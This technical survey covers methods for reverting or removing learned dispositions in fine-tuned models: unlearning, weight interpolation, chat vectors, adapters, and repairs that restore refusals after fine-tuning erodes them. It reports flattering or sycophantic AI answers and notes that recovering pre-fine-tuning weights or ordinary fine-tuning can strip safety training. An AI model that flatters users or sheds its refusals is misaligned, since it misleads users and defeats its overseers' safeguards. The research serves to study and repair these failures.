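Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen material, comes closer to the problem of removing a disposition while keeping recent knowledge, because some of its tests score recent knowledge separately from old knowledge. One such test, TOFU, uses 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a language model on all of them, then try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the material and keep the rest. TOFU tests the removal of facts rather than a disposition, but the model learned the facts it should keep in the same fine-tuning as the facts it should forget.

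Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried plain negation on this test in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the unwanted authors alone, then subtracted the resulting vector from the model trained on all the authors. The vector is a substitute, because that model was trained in a single run and there was no separate record of the weight change due to the unwanted authors.

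They measured extraction strength, which is high if a model can complete a memorised answer word for word after seeing only a little of it. In a Llama model with a billion weights, averaged over the three sizes of request, plain subtraction lowered the score on the unwanted authors from 0.726 to 0.059. A model that had never seen those authors scored 0.064, so the removal was about complete. But the score on the authors to be kept also fell, from 0.737 to 0.207. In *SAGE*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured 0.055 for the same model before it had seen any of the authors, so plain subtraction retained about 22% of the recent knowledge. In a model with three billion weights, it retained about 29%.

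Meanwhile, the model still did well on questions about real authors and world facts, which it had learned in pre-training. A researcher who tested only this older knowledge, as was done in 2022, would have missed most of the damage.

Cai and colleagues traced the damage to particular weights. Most of the 30 largest entries in the subtracted vector changed their weights in a direction that made the model worse at answering questions about the authors it was meant to remember. This is not very surprising, since training on any of the invented authors probably also teaches the model how to answer this kind of question, and subtracting the vector removes that too.

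Their remedy, PerTA, gives each weight its own strength. They compute how sensitive the loss is to a weight on the unwanted material (g_f) and on the material to be kept (g_r), and subtract only a fraction of that weight's entry:

fraction = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

A weight with sensitivities of 3 and 1 loses 75% of its entry, and one with 1 and 3 loses 25%. A second version squares the sensitivities first, which changes these fractions to 90% and 10%. The squared version retained about 53% of the recent knowledge in the smaller model and 67% in the larger one. Forgetting was only slightly worse, with a score on the unwanted authors of 0.080 instead of 0.059 in the smaller model. A single fraction for all weights could also give reasonable results, but only if the researchers picked it well.

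SAGE repairs an edit that somebody has already made. It runs 128 examples of the knowledge to be kept through the model and records what enters each layer. If those inputs vary strongly along some direction, a weight change that acts on that direction will disturb many of the answers to be kept. SAGE therefore shrinks the change along each direction by the factor

1 / (1 + λσ²)

where σ measures how strongly the inputs use the direction and λ sets how strict the correction is. With λ = 5, a direction with σ² = 1 keeps a sixth of its change, and one with σ² = 0.01 keeps 95%. A final step rescales the whole edit so that the model still forgets what it should.

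On TOFU, with models of one to eight billion weights, SAGE raised the average score on the facts to be kept from 0.587 to 0.741. Measured from the models' scores before fine-tuning, retention rose from about 65% to 84%, without reducing forgetting. The gain depended heavily on the edit. When the smallest model was asked to forget 5% of the material, the score rose from 0.232 to 0.660 with one unlearning method, but only from 0.131 to 0.180 with another. Zhang and colleagues applied SAGE to edits made by training a model to forget, so they did not test how much it would help after subtracting a task vector.

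Both methods start from an edit that targets the unwanted material. *UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) instead looks for the unwanted part of the total weight change from one joint fine-tune. For each layer, it finds the main directions that the unwanted examples use and those that the other examples use. It then subtracts the part of the weight change that acts on the unwanted directions, but subtracts less where the two sets overlap.

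One experiment compared plain negation with Unmerge on image classifiers that had to forget five related classes, such as kinds of tree. A network retrained without those classes scored 80.5% on test images from the remaining classes. Plain negation scored 72.8% and still recognised 2.3% of the forgotten images, while Unmerge scored 79.3% and recognised 0.1%.

The method removes whatever the unwanted examples have in common. When Tang and colleagues used it to make a network forget half the photographs of each kind of tree, it damaged recognition of the other half equally. It had almost no effect on a random selection of images, because those images had no common feature.

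This is encouraging for dispositions, because flattering answers have something in common. But the method also needs the unwanted examples to differ from the rest. In Case C, where the medical consultations are accurate but fawning, the two sets of directions would largely overlap, so the method would probably either make almost none of the edit or remove some medical knowledge along with the flattery.

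All three methods also require some of the material that the network should keep, but not much. PerTA worked about as well with a fifth of its examples as with all of them, and SAGE used 128 examples, roughly 3% of the facts to be kept. A network's owner would therefore benefit from saving a sample of everything it is trained on, even if saving all of it is too expensive.

### Mixing the old weights with the new

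Interpolation needs neither examples nor a record of the character edit, only the old checkpoint. Wortsman and colleagues introduced a well-known version, WiSE-FT, in 2022. It averages a model's weights before and after fine-tuning:

mixed weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × new weights

The mixing weight α is the new model's share in the weighted average, so α = 1 leaves the new model unchanged and α = 0 fully restores the old one.

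In *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to 18 instruct models, which are trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. They mixed each one with its base model, the version from before that training, in steps of one eighth. They then scored the mixtures on 21 language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with a few solved examples in each prompt. Every model scored best at some α below 1, and for 17 of the 18, a mixture beat both the base model and the instruct model. Llama-3 8B, for example, scored 59.4 as a base model, 58.3 as an instruct model and 61.9 halfway between them.

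One possible reason is that instruction tuning makes models chatty, which gets in the way when a task calls for a short, exact answer. If so, mixing weakened that disposition and let the models use an ability they already had. Mixing also weakened a disposition that most users want. When a language model compared answers to open-ended requests with GPT-4's, Llama-3 8B's best mixture won 15.8 percentage points less often than the full instruct model. For the other models, the drop ranged from 0.9 to 16.6 points.

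Instruction following was harder to remove from larger models. With three eighths of the instruction tuning removed (α = 0.625), Llama-2 70B scored 5.9% higher on the language tasks than the instruct model, while its win rate on open-ended requests fell by at most 1% in relative terms. This helps a developer who wants to keep instruction following, but an unwanted habit might be just as hard to remove.

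Results with robots are more hopeful. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to wipe a whiteboard or put plates in a drying rack from 50 to 100 demonstrations. After ordinary fine-tuning, the robot succeeded 70–80% of the time in the scene used for the demonstrations, but only 30–50% of the time with different objects, backgrounds or camera angles. Averaging the network's weights with those from before fine-tuning raised success in the changed scenes to more than 60% for the plates and nearly 80% for the whiteboard. The averaged networks also did about as well as the original on 44 older tasks. Averaging kept the new skill and reduced an unwanted side effect of fine-tuning, the robot's overreliance on details of the demonstrations.

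The researchers also gave different parts of the network their own mixing weights. In one simulated task, an α of 0.8 for the language part and 1 for the parts that process images and control movement worked best. Across three simulated tasks, averaging only the language part did about as well as averaging everything. Separate mixing weights can make interpolation more selective, but they help with reversion only if the character edit and the later knowledge are stored in different parts of the network.

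Yadav and colleagues also taught the two real skills in sequence. They averaged the network after it had learned to rack plates, trained it further on the whiteboard task, and averaged again. The final network was better at racking plates than a network trained on old and new tasks together without averaging. So a skill can survive two rounds of averaging with further training in between, though they did not try to restore an earlier disposition.

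### Why some behaviours return sooner than others

*CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a mixing path. The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a small vision-language model a navigation task, then mixed its weights with those of its earlier version. As side effects, training made the model better at MMStar, a general test about images, and worse at counting objects. The table shows some of the scores.

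| α | Navigation | MMStar | Counting | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (old model) | 3.5% | 46.7% | 82.5% | 58.4% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 54.8% | 82.3% | 57.4% |
| 0.4 | 19.9% | 60.1% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| 0.5 | 55.3% | 61.5% | 78.6% | 38.3% |
| 0.6 | 71.5% | 59.2% | 74.1% | 57.6% |
| 0.8 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 72.5% | 59.1% |
| 1 (new model) | 78.7% | 58.7% | 71.3% | 59.2% |

At α = 0.4, the model showed the full improvement on MMStar but could barely navigate. Its navigation score rose sharply at about α = 0.5 and peaked at 71.5%, so no mixture matched the fully trained model.

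Suppose a developer wanted to undo the damage to counting and keep the navigation skill. A mixing weight of 0.4 undoes 96% of the damage but retains only 22% of the new skill, while a weight of 0.6 undoes 25% and retains 90%. The halfway mixture undoes 65% and retains 69%, but on RealWorldQA, a test with questions about everyday scenes, it scores about 20 points below both of the models that were mixed. Networks from one checkpoint are supposed to avoid this kind of error barrier, and a developer who tested only navigation and counting would have missed it.

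Kumar and colleagues did much better with a method that works during training. They penalised the model whenever its predictions on sequences of random tokens (the word pieces that such models read) drifted from those of the old model. The resulting model scored 87.0% on navigation and 79.6% on counting. The method can't repair a network already trained without it, but the result shows that one network can have both abilities and that no such network lies on the straight line between the old and new weights.

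Interpolation shrinks the weight changes from the character edit and from later learning by the same factor. If every behaviour changed in proportion to the weights, undoing half of the flattery would also remove half of the tax knowledge. The actual result can be better or worse because behaviour often changes abruptly when one possible answer becomes more likely than another.

For example, suppose a network always gives the answer to which it assigns the highest score. On a tax question, the right answer is 1 point behind in the old checkpoint and 6 points ahead in the present network. When a user shows it a bad poem, flattery is 2 points behind honesty in the old checkpoint and 3 points ahead in the present network. If the scores change in proportion to α, the leads are

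right tax answer: −1 + 7α

flattery: −2 + 5α

The network answers the tax question correctly when α is above about 0.14 and flatters when α is above 0.4. At 0.3, it answers the tax question correctly and doesn't flatter the poem. If training had instead pushed flattery far past its turning point and tax knowledge only a little past, mixing would remove the tax knowledge first. Mixing best preserves whatever training pushed furthest past the point where behaviour changes, whether that is knowledge or a disposition.

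This suggests that some more training on the knowledge before mixing could help the model retain it at a smaller α. But further training could also strengthen the flattery or change the weights in unexpected ways, and none of these experiments tested this.

Tasks with many steps can lose more of the improvement from fine-tuning when weights are mixed. Suppose fine-tuning raises a network's success rate on a single step from 70% to 98%, and the halfway mixture gets 84%, which is half of the improvement. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, success rises from 3% to 82% with full fine-tuning but reaches only 17% with the halfway mixture, less than a fifth of the improvement. Something like this may explain why navigation appeared so late in the sweep, although Kumar and colleagues did not test this. A mind that learned a trade during its two edited years would have learned many long tasks,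 so a test of short exam questions could overstate how much of the trade survives mixing.

### Putting back what averaging removed

Merging several fine-tuned models weakens each one's changes, which is how averaging can dilute a harmful adapter. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HR-Merge*, tested whether the lost abilities could be recovered. They merged eight CLIP models, each fine-tuned on a different task, and the merged model kept an average of 93.3% of the individual models' accuracy. For each task, they then subtracted the merged weight change from the individual model's weight change. Adding back only the largest 10% of the entries in this difference raised accuracy on that task to 99.1% of the individual model's, and adding back the largest 20% raised it to 99.8%.

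So most of what a merge loses can be restored by adding back a small part of the original weight change, if that change was saved. This could help after a partial reversion. If averaging has removed some of a model's flattery and some of its knowledge of tax law, the developer could add back the largest missing entries from the saved tax-training change. But the eight vectors all started from the same pre-trained weights, as in Case A. In Case B, the tax-training change also contains adjustments to the edited character, so adding it back might restore some of what the developer had just removed.

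When Huang and colleagues repaired one task and measured another, accuracy on the second task fell in all 56 combinations, by 11.7 points on average. The largest drop was 27.9 points on traffic signs, after a repair for handwritten digits. They address this by merging the residuals instead of adding them, with more weight on the tasks that lost most. In a language model with six merged adapters, this raised the weakest task from 83.6% to 90.0% of its specialist's accuracy, but the average over all six rose only from 93.3% to 94.3%.

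## Changes stored apart: adapters and recorded training stages

Developers of open models often release both a base model and its instruct, or chat, version. The difference between their weights contains every change that instruction training made. Since 2023, researchers have used such differences to make models that have learned something new respond the way an existing instruct model does.

### Putting an old manner on top of new knowledge

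Suppose a developer wants a chat model to learn Chinese. Training the chat model directly on Chinese text tends to wear away its chat behaviour. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, found a way around this with Llama 2, a language model from Meta:

1. They subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's. They call this difference, *m*, the chat vector.
2. They trained the base model on 3.1 billion tokens of mostly Traditional Chinese text, using ordinary next-word prediction. This step, called continued pretraining, changed the weights by *k*.
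3. They added the chat vector to the result, which gave θ + *k* + *m*.

Here the developer keeps the new knowledge and adds the old manner to it, which is like a rollback in reverse. Both changes start from θ, as in case A. Training the chat model further would instead put *k* on top of *m*, as in case B.

Huang and colleagues tried both approaches. The table compares three networks, each with 13 billion weights, that were trained on the same Chinese text and then on about 80,000 Chinese instructions with answers. GPT-4 rated the networks' own answers out of ten.

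| Network | Rating | Unsafe replies on the topic of insults |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no chat vector | 6.13 | 66.0% |
| Chat model trained further | 6.46 | 13.0% |
| Base model, chat vector added at the end | 7.37 | 7.5% |

The evidence about knowledge is much weaker. On TMMLU+, a multiple-choice exam in Traditional Chinese, a smaller network scored 25.9% before the addition and 26.9% after it. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so the network had hardly any measurable knowledge to lose.

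The chat vector also carried an unwanted habit of answering in English. When it was added to another Chinese model, only 20.9% of replies to the safety prompts were in Chinese. At half strength this rose to 99.9%, but the rating fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and the rate of unsafe replies about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Halving the vector worked much better in a version of the model that had already learned from Chinese instructions, which then answered entirely in Chinese with about the same rating as before. A recorded stage contains everything the stage taught, so restoring a character from such a record will also restore its incidental habits, unless other training suppresses them.

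Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, followed the same three steps with Llama 3 and called the difference an instruction residual. The new material was roughly two million news articles published after the model's training data ended. The table shows results for an 8-billion-weight model trained on a billion tokens of this news. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a minimum word count, MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school maths.

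| Test | Original instruct model | Instruct model trained on news | Base model trained on news, residual added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 35.3% | 22.6% | 37.5% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 65.5% | 67.5% |
| GSM8K, right answer | 75.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, right answer in the expected format | 75.0% | 55.4% | 49.5% |

Adding the residual restored instruction following and nearly all of the mathematical ability. But about a third of the correct answers to the maths problems were in the wrong format, which almost never happened with the original instruct model. Much of the earlier behaviour can therefore return without a small habit such as formatting answers correctly, and a test of instruction following alone would not have revealed this. Jindal and colleagues did not test the network on the content of the news articles, so it is unclear how much it learned from them or retained after the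 residual was added.

The method also worked poorly in small models. Adding Llama 3's residual to the Llama 3.1 base model closed 81% of the gap in average score between that base model and the Llama 3.1 instruct model. The same operation between two versions of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights closed about 5% of the gap.

Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, treat the instruct-minus-base difference as an adapter that a developer can detach and reattach. In the version of the formula given by *RE-AdaptIR* (2024), the knowledge and the manner each have their own strength:

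new weights = base weights + α × knowledge change + β × instruction change

If the two changes interfere, a developer could therefore restore the old manner in full and slightly weaken the knowledge change, or keep the knowledge change in full and restore slightly less of the old manner. Interpolation between two checkpoints does not allow this.

### Newer tests of the same arithmetic

These results are at least two years old and come from models that are weak by current standards. Later studies used the same arithmetic, and one tested the new knowledge directly. In *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 base models on a document absent from their earlier training data, added the recorded difference between the instruct and base weights, and asked 60 questions about the document. The ordinary instruct models answered none correctly. The new models,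 with 8 and 70 billion weights, each answered 76.7% correctly and followed instructions slightly better than the ordinary instruct models.

The networks lost some other abilities. The smaller network's score for using software tools fell from 67.9% to 56.5%, and its score on one of two programming tests fell from 69.5% to 60.4%. The larger network lost 4.4 and 1.2 points on the same tests. Cao and colleagues don't report the networks' scores on the 60 questions before the addition, so we can tell that much of the knowledge survived but not what share.

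A recorded difference in weights can also become out of date as the network changes. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five pre-training checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open language model, on the same 220,000 maths examples. They recorded the difference in weights for each checkpoint, then applied the differences from the earlier checkpoints to the last one.

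| Where the record came from | GSM8K score of the last checkpoint |
|---|---|
| No record added | 65.5% |
| 300,000 steps into the first stage | 19.6% |
| 600,000 steps into the first stage | 17.3% |
| End of the first stage, at 929,000 steps | 70.3% |
| Halfway through the short second stage | 77.1% |
| The last checkpoint's own fine-tuning | 75.5% |

Weight changes recorded at a nearby checkpoint worked as well as fresh fine-tuning, but those from a much earlier one did severe damage. Lin and colleagues conclude that for a transfer to work, the two checkpoints must be linearly connected, meaning that error doesn't rise along the straight line between their weights. But the early checkpoints were also much worse at maths, so the changes recorded from them may have been of lower quality.

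Subtracting a character edit after two years of learning raises the same problem, because the developer would be using the record at a different point in weight space from where it was made. The records that failed came from hundreds of thousands of pre-training steps earlier. Ordinary fine-tuning moves a network much less than that, so after only a few rounds of it, the network may still be close enough for the old record to work. But Lin and colleagues added recorded changes to networks that had never contained them, whereas in case B the later training has also adjusted the network to the edit.

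### Reasoning vectors

In the work discussed so far, the record covers all of a model's instruction training. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, tried to isolate one stage. They took two public versions of Qwen2.5 that had trained on the same maths problems, one by imitating worked answers and the other with reinforcement learning as well. They subtracted the first model's weights from the second's, hoping to cancel out what both had learned from the problems and leave only what reinforcement learning had added.

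Adding this reasoning vector to an instruct model with 1.5 billion weights raised its GSM8K score from 45.1% to 47.7%, or to 50.0% when the prompt also told it to think step by step. Subtracting the vector lowered the score to 33.4%. Each figure comes from a single run. The 11.7-point drop is more than four times the 2.6-point gain from addition alone, and any weight change of that size might cause some of the drop. As in most negation experiments, the subtraction also pushed the model past its original weights.

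Oguchi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors*, added a similar record to a model specialised in Japanese. The model then solved 10 of 30 problems from a difficult maths competition in Japanese, up from 4. The researchers counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, which favours a model that writes long chains of reasoning and mentions many numbers. They did not test whether the model's Japanese had got worse.

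### Mixing adapters

Adapters make it easier to keep changes apart. Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, trained one adapter on about 17,000 Portuguese oil-drilling reports and another on questions and answers about drilling. They trained one version of the first adapter on the instruct model and another on its base model, then attached each to the instruct model. The instruct model gave better answers with the version trained on the base model, at every stage of training and in both model families they tried. This agrees with the results for chat vectors and instruction residuals. New knowledge disturbs a network's way of responding less if the network learns it without that way of responding in place.

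Qwen's answers improved most with the drilling adapter at 0.3 of its strength, and the improvement disappeared at full strength. For Llama, the best strength was 0.4. But the scores measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so an adapter that made the network write in the terse style of a drilling report could lower the score without making the answers less accurate. *GIFT* (2026) tries to prevent the mismatch during training. It trains the base model but weights each token according to the instruct model's confidence in it, so that the resulting adapter suits the instruct model better.

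When Guerra and colleagues mixed the two adapters, Llama's best score rose slightly, from 75.5% to 76.0%, and Qwen gained nothing. Their software mixed the adapters' thin matrices instead of the products. With a share λ for the drilling adapter (B₁A₁) and 1 − λ for the question adapter (B₂A₂), this gives

λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂ + √(λ(1 − λ)) × (B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Neither training run produced the terms in the last bracket. At Llama's best setting, λ = 0.2, their coefficient is 0.4, twice that of the drilling adapter. Subtracting 0.2 × B₁A₁ later to remove the drilling adapter would leave all of these terms in place.

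Mixing adapters can also bring back behaviour that one of them was suppressing. In *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, Zou (2026) started from Qwen3-14B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and mixed an adapter trained on medical texts with one trained to follow instructions. As the medical adapter's share grew, the model started to write out its reasoning again, even when the prompt forbade it. It followed instructions less well, but its medical knowledge stayed the same or improved.

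Zou reports 3 to 15 times as much visible reasoning as with the instruction adapter alone. However, this ratio is for the medical adapter at a 100% share, with no instruction adapter, so it is weak evidence about mixtures of the two. The detailed tables cover models with neither adapter. The medical training material may also have contained written-out reasoning, in which case the medical adapter could have taught some of the behaviour that seemed to return.

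The experiment illustrates that reverting an edit by detaching its adapter exposes whatever the rest of the network would do without it. The network's owner wants this if the edit merely covered the old character. But if the adapter was also suppressing some other tendency, that will come back too.

### Adapters trained one after another

In the studies so far, the knowledge and the manner mostly came from separate training runs, but companies often teach one network several things in turn. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, trained models this way for customer support. One model learned to recognise customers' intentions, then to answer questions, summarise dialogues and respond as a chatbot. A second model first learned to list the tasks left over after a phone call, then learned three other skills. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters and tested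 each model at the end of the sequence.

| First skill and method | Before any fine-tuning | Trained on this skill alone | After the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions, full fine-tuning | 89.7 | 99.5 | 25.9 |
| Intentions, adapters | 89.7 | 97.8 | 78.6 |
| Tasks after a call, full fine-tuning | 49.2 | 61.3 | 46.1 |
| Tasks after a call, adapters | 49.2 | 65.0 | 57.8 |

Adapters did much better than full fine-tuning, but the networks using them still forgot a lot. Three of the four networks ended up worse at their first skill than they were before any fine-tuning. Only the second model with adapters kept some of what it learned in the first stage, about 54%. Skills near the end of the sequence survived better. When the researchers reversed the order, recognising intentions came last and scored 98.9 even with full fine-tuning.

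So freezing the original weights does not stop later adapter training from interfering with what earlier adapter training taught. But a developer who saves a separate adapter for each stage can fully roll back the training one stage at a time by detaching the adapters, starting with the last. To undo an early character edit and keep the later skills, the developer would have to remove an early adapter while leaving the later ones attached, which Laskar and colleagues did not try.

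They did average single-skill specialists with the original models. One specialist had learned to classify the outcome of a call into one of 30 categories, but had become almost useless at tasks that require writing. Its score for listing tasks after a call had dropped from 49.2 to 3.6. A mixture with only 20% of the specialist's weight change scored 46.7 on that task. It scored 77.8 at classifying outcomes, compared with 84.4 for the specialist and 49.8 for the original model. By the formulas given at the beginning, the mixture undid about 95% of the damage and retained 81% of the new skill.

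This is unusually good for a case where one fine-tune taught both the skill and the unwanted tendency. The specialist may have learned to answer every request with a category, a habit that a small weight change is not enough to maintain when the prompt asks for a summary. The useful range was narrow, because at 40% the model had largely lost another skill, naming the purpose of a call. Halfway mixtures also did badly with the smallest model, which lost an average of 9.6 points on the skills it had just learned from the company's own calls.

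### Recovering original weights that nobody kept

All of these methods need the weights from before the change. If those are lost, it may still be possible to reconstruct them from other models with the same origin. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, do this with several models that were fine-tuned with LoRA and whose adapters developers had merged into the weights. Each available matrix is then the lost original W plus an unknown low-rank change Mᵢ:

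W′ᵢ = W + Mᵢ

Recovering W takes more than two such models. With only one, almost any guess for W that differs from W′ by a low-rank change would fit. With two, subtracting one from the other cancels W and leaves M₁ − M₂, which can be split into two low-rank changes in many ways. Each further model has to fit the same W, which rules out more wrong answers.

The method, Spectral DeTuning, starts by averaging all the fine-tuned matrices as a first guess for W. It then repeats two steps:

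1. Subtract the current guess from each fine-tuned matrix and keep only the strongest few directions of the remainder, as many as the adapter's rank. This is an estimate of each adapter.
2. Subtract each estimated adapter from its own model and average the results. This is the new guess for W.

The recovery method doesn't require training data or running the models. Five fine-tuned versions were enough to recover an image classifier and the image generator Stable Diffusion. For Mistral-7B, a language model, the researchers used 12 versions after supervised fine-tuning and 8 after training on human preferences. The recovered Mistral gave responses very similar to the original's, and the calculation took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

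The fine-tuned models must all come from the same original. The method can detect a model that doesn't, because its difference from the others is a full-rank matrix, while models from the same original differ by a low-rank matrix. The same comparison can be used to find the adapters' ranks if nobody recorded them. The method does not work for full fine-tuning, where the changes need not have low rank.

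Horwitz and colleagues present this as a security problem, since it could undo a model's safety training. The owner of an edited network could use it to recover lost starting weights. By itself, it would only allow a full rollback, because subtracting the recovered W from the present network gives the sum of the character edit and the later learning. To separate them, the owner would also need a copy from just after the edit, or a sibling model that had received only the same edit.

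### Records for a clean reversal

The most useful precaution has to come before the later learning starts. A developer who has edited a network's character can keep the unedited weights, train them on all new material, and then add the edit to produce the network that people use. This turns case B into case A, so the developer can later subtract the edit cleanly. The experiments with chat vectors and instruction residuals suggest that the combined network will work reasonably well in the meantime.

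This would be an odd arrangement for a digital mind. The mind would operate with the edited character, and the developer would train an unedited copy on a record of what it did and experienced. Facts and procedures might transfer well, but it is less clear what the copy would learn from conversations in which it would have behaved differently.

If the later training has to start from the edited network, the developer should save the weights before and after every stage and keep each adapter as a separate file. The developer should also record the adapter's scaling factor, the exact version of the weights it was trained on, and the rule and strengths of any mixture. LoRA software usually multiplies BA by a fixed scaling factor, which was 2 in the drilling study, so someone who had saved only the two matrices would subtract only half of the edit.

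The network's shape and vocabulary also have to stay the same. When Huang and colleagues applied the method to a Chinese version of Mistral with a different vocabulary size, they had to leave out the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. An edit stored partly in those layers could not be fully subtracted from a network that had since gained new tokens.

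## Restoring safe behaviour after a fine-tune that also taught a useful task

Case C, where one training run teaches something useful and also changes a disposition, is common. Companies take chat models that refuse dangerous requests and fine-tune them for tasks such as summarising dialogues or answering medical questions. This often weakens the refusals, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. Engineers who want the refusals back can't just subtract the recorded weight change, because that would also remove the new skill.

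The damage fine-tuning does to safe behaviour varies widely. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) present SafeTune, software for measuring and repairing this damage. They fine-tuned models on harmless data in 16 combinations of model and subject, and the average refusal rate on harmful requests fell in 15 of them. Training on maths problems lowered it by at most 5.6 percentage points, and training on general instructions by 26 to 44 points. Training on computer code cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but hardly affected Qwen3-4B's.

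### Taking back part of the change

The simplest repair is to average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning it on conversations between patients and doctors.

| Model | Complied with harmful requests, AdvBench | Complied with harmful requests, HEx-PHI | Medical score |
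|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 1.2% | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuned | 30.1% | 38.9% | 0.57 |
| Weighted average | 0.3% | 4.1% | 0.57 |

By the formulas given at the beginning, averaging undid 99% of the damage on one safety test and 92% on the other, and kept the whole gain in the medical score. However, that score measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, so it is weak evidence of medical accuracy. Averaging did much less for a smaller model, Gemma-2B, where compliance on AdvBench fell only from 4.8% to 4.6%. None of the training data was harmful, and harmful data may do damage that is harder to undo by averaging.

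Projection methods are meant to be more selective. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) projects the weight changes of selected layers onto directions associated with safety. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), the method needs only the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned base. It replaces a weight change with its projection if the two differ by more than a set threshold.

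For example, suppose fine-tuning moves two weights by (3, 4) and the safety direction is (1, 0). The projection is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity to the original change is 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, the method discards the 4, whether that part of the change taught the model something harmful or useful.

SafeDelta also suppresses parts of the weight change that affect safety. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2024) describes a related method, IRR, which identifies the unsafe entries in the weight change and removes them.

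### Adding safety back

Other repairs leave the fine-tune as it is and add something to it. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA, which adds a safety vector: the weights of a safe model minus those of a deliberately unsafe copy. They assume that the fine-tune consists of a useful change minus some multiple λ of this vector. Adding the vector back at strength γ then gives

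original weights + useful change − (λ − γ) × safety vector

If γ equals λ, the damage cancels exactly. But nobody knows λ, and Bhardwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for every task. If λ is less than 0.5, the model ends up with more of the safety vector than it originally had. Averaged over five fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat and several safety tests, RESTA lowered the rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after adapter training, and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning.

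A safety vector also contains changes that have nothing to do with safety. *EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce these by training the vector in the tangent space, where task vectors interfere less with one another. It then rescales the vector to limit the damage to the user's task.

*LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) filters the safety vector instead. The method runs 128 harmful requests, paired with refusals, through the original model, finds the main directions in each layer's output, and adds only the part of the vector that lies along them. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench after being fine-tuned to classify news articles. RESTA raised this to 51% but lowered classification accuracy from 86% to 69%. LSSF raised it to 100%, with 85% accuracy. On a harder classification task, RESTA lowered accuracy from 63% to 25%, while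 accuracy was 64% with LSSF. Most of the damage from adding the unfiltered vector therefore seems to come from parts of it that aren't necessary for refusals.

Brief retraining may also be enough. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) train the damaged model for ten passes on a single harmful request paired with a polite refusal. They find that the main directions of the training gradient from one general refusal largely overlap with those from a full set of refusals, so one example pushes the weights in roughly the same direction as many would.

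In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on database queries mixed with harmful examples raised compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 96.7%, and the repair lowered it to 0%. Fine-tuning also raised the score for database queries from 26.4 to 97.3. The score was 97.1 after the repair, so the model retained 99.7% of the gain. This is one of the cleanest results for case C because the test measured both the disposition and the skill before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning and after the repair.

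Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, train the repair before the user's fine-tune takes place. They alternate between two steps:

1. With the patch switched off, they train a copy of the original model a little further on harmful and ordinary data, to imitate what a user's fine-tune might do.
2. They freeze the copy, switch the patch on and train only the patch, so that the combined model refuses harmful requests and still handles ordinary ones.

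The patch is a LoRA adapter that a company can add to any model fine-tuned from the same original. The full method, which trains the patch on many stages of damage, gave a safety rate of 100%, compared with 16% for a patch trained only on the undamaged model and 9% for one trained only on the most damaged copy.

### The repairs compared on mixed data

In July 2026, Li and colleagues compared seven methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They fine-tuned each model to summarise dialogues, write SQL database queries or solve school maths problems, and mixed harmful examples into the data each time. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe, and the second is the task score. SPF constrains the fine-tune while it is running.

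| Repair | Llama, summaries | Llama, SQL | Llama, maths | Qwen, summaries | Qwen, SQL | Qwen, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 47 | 20 / 76 | 12 / 40 | 2 / 50 | 4 / 77 | 1 / 59 |
| RESTA | 13 / 48 | 21 / 76 | 21 / 43 | 30 / 49 | 4 / 78 | 50 / 63 |
| EnchTable | 14 / 48 | 21 / 77 | 22 / 43 | 24 / 50 | 5 / 78 | 44 / 64 |
| SafeLoRA | 83 / 8 | 93 / 49 | 92 / 33 | 86 / 50 | 68 / 90 | 99 / 67 |
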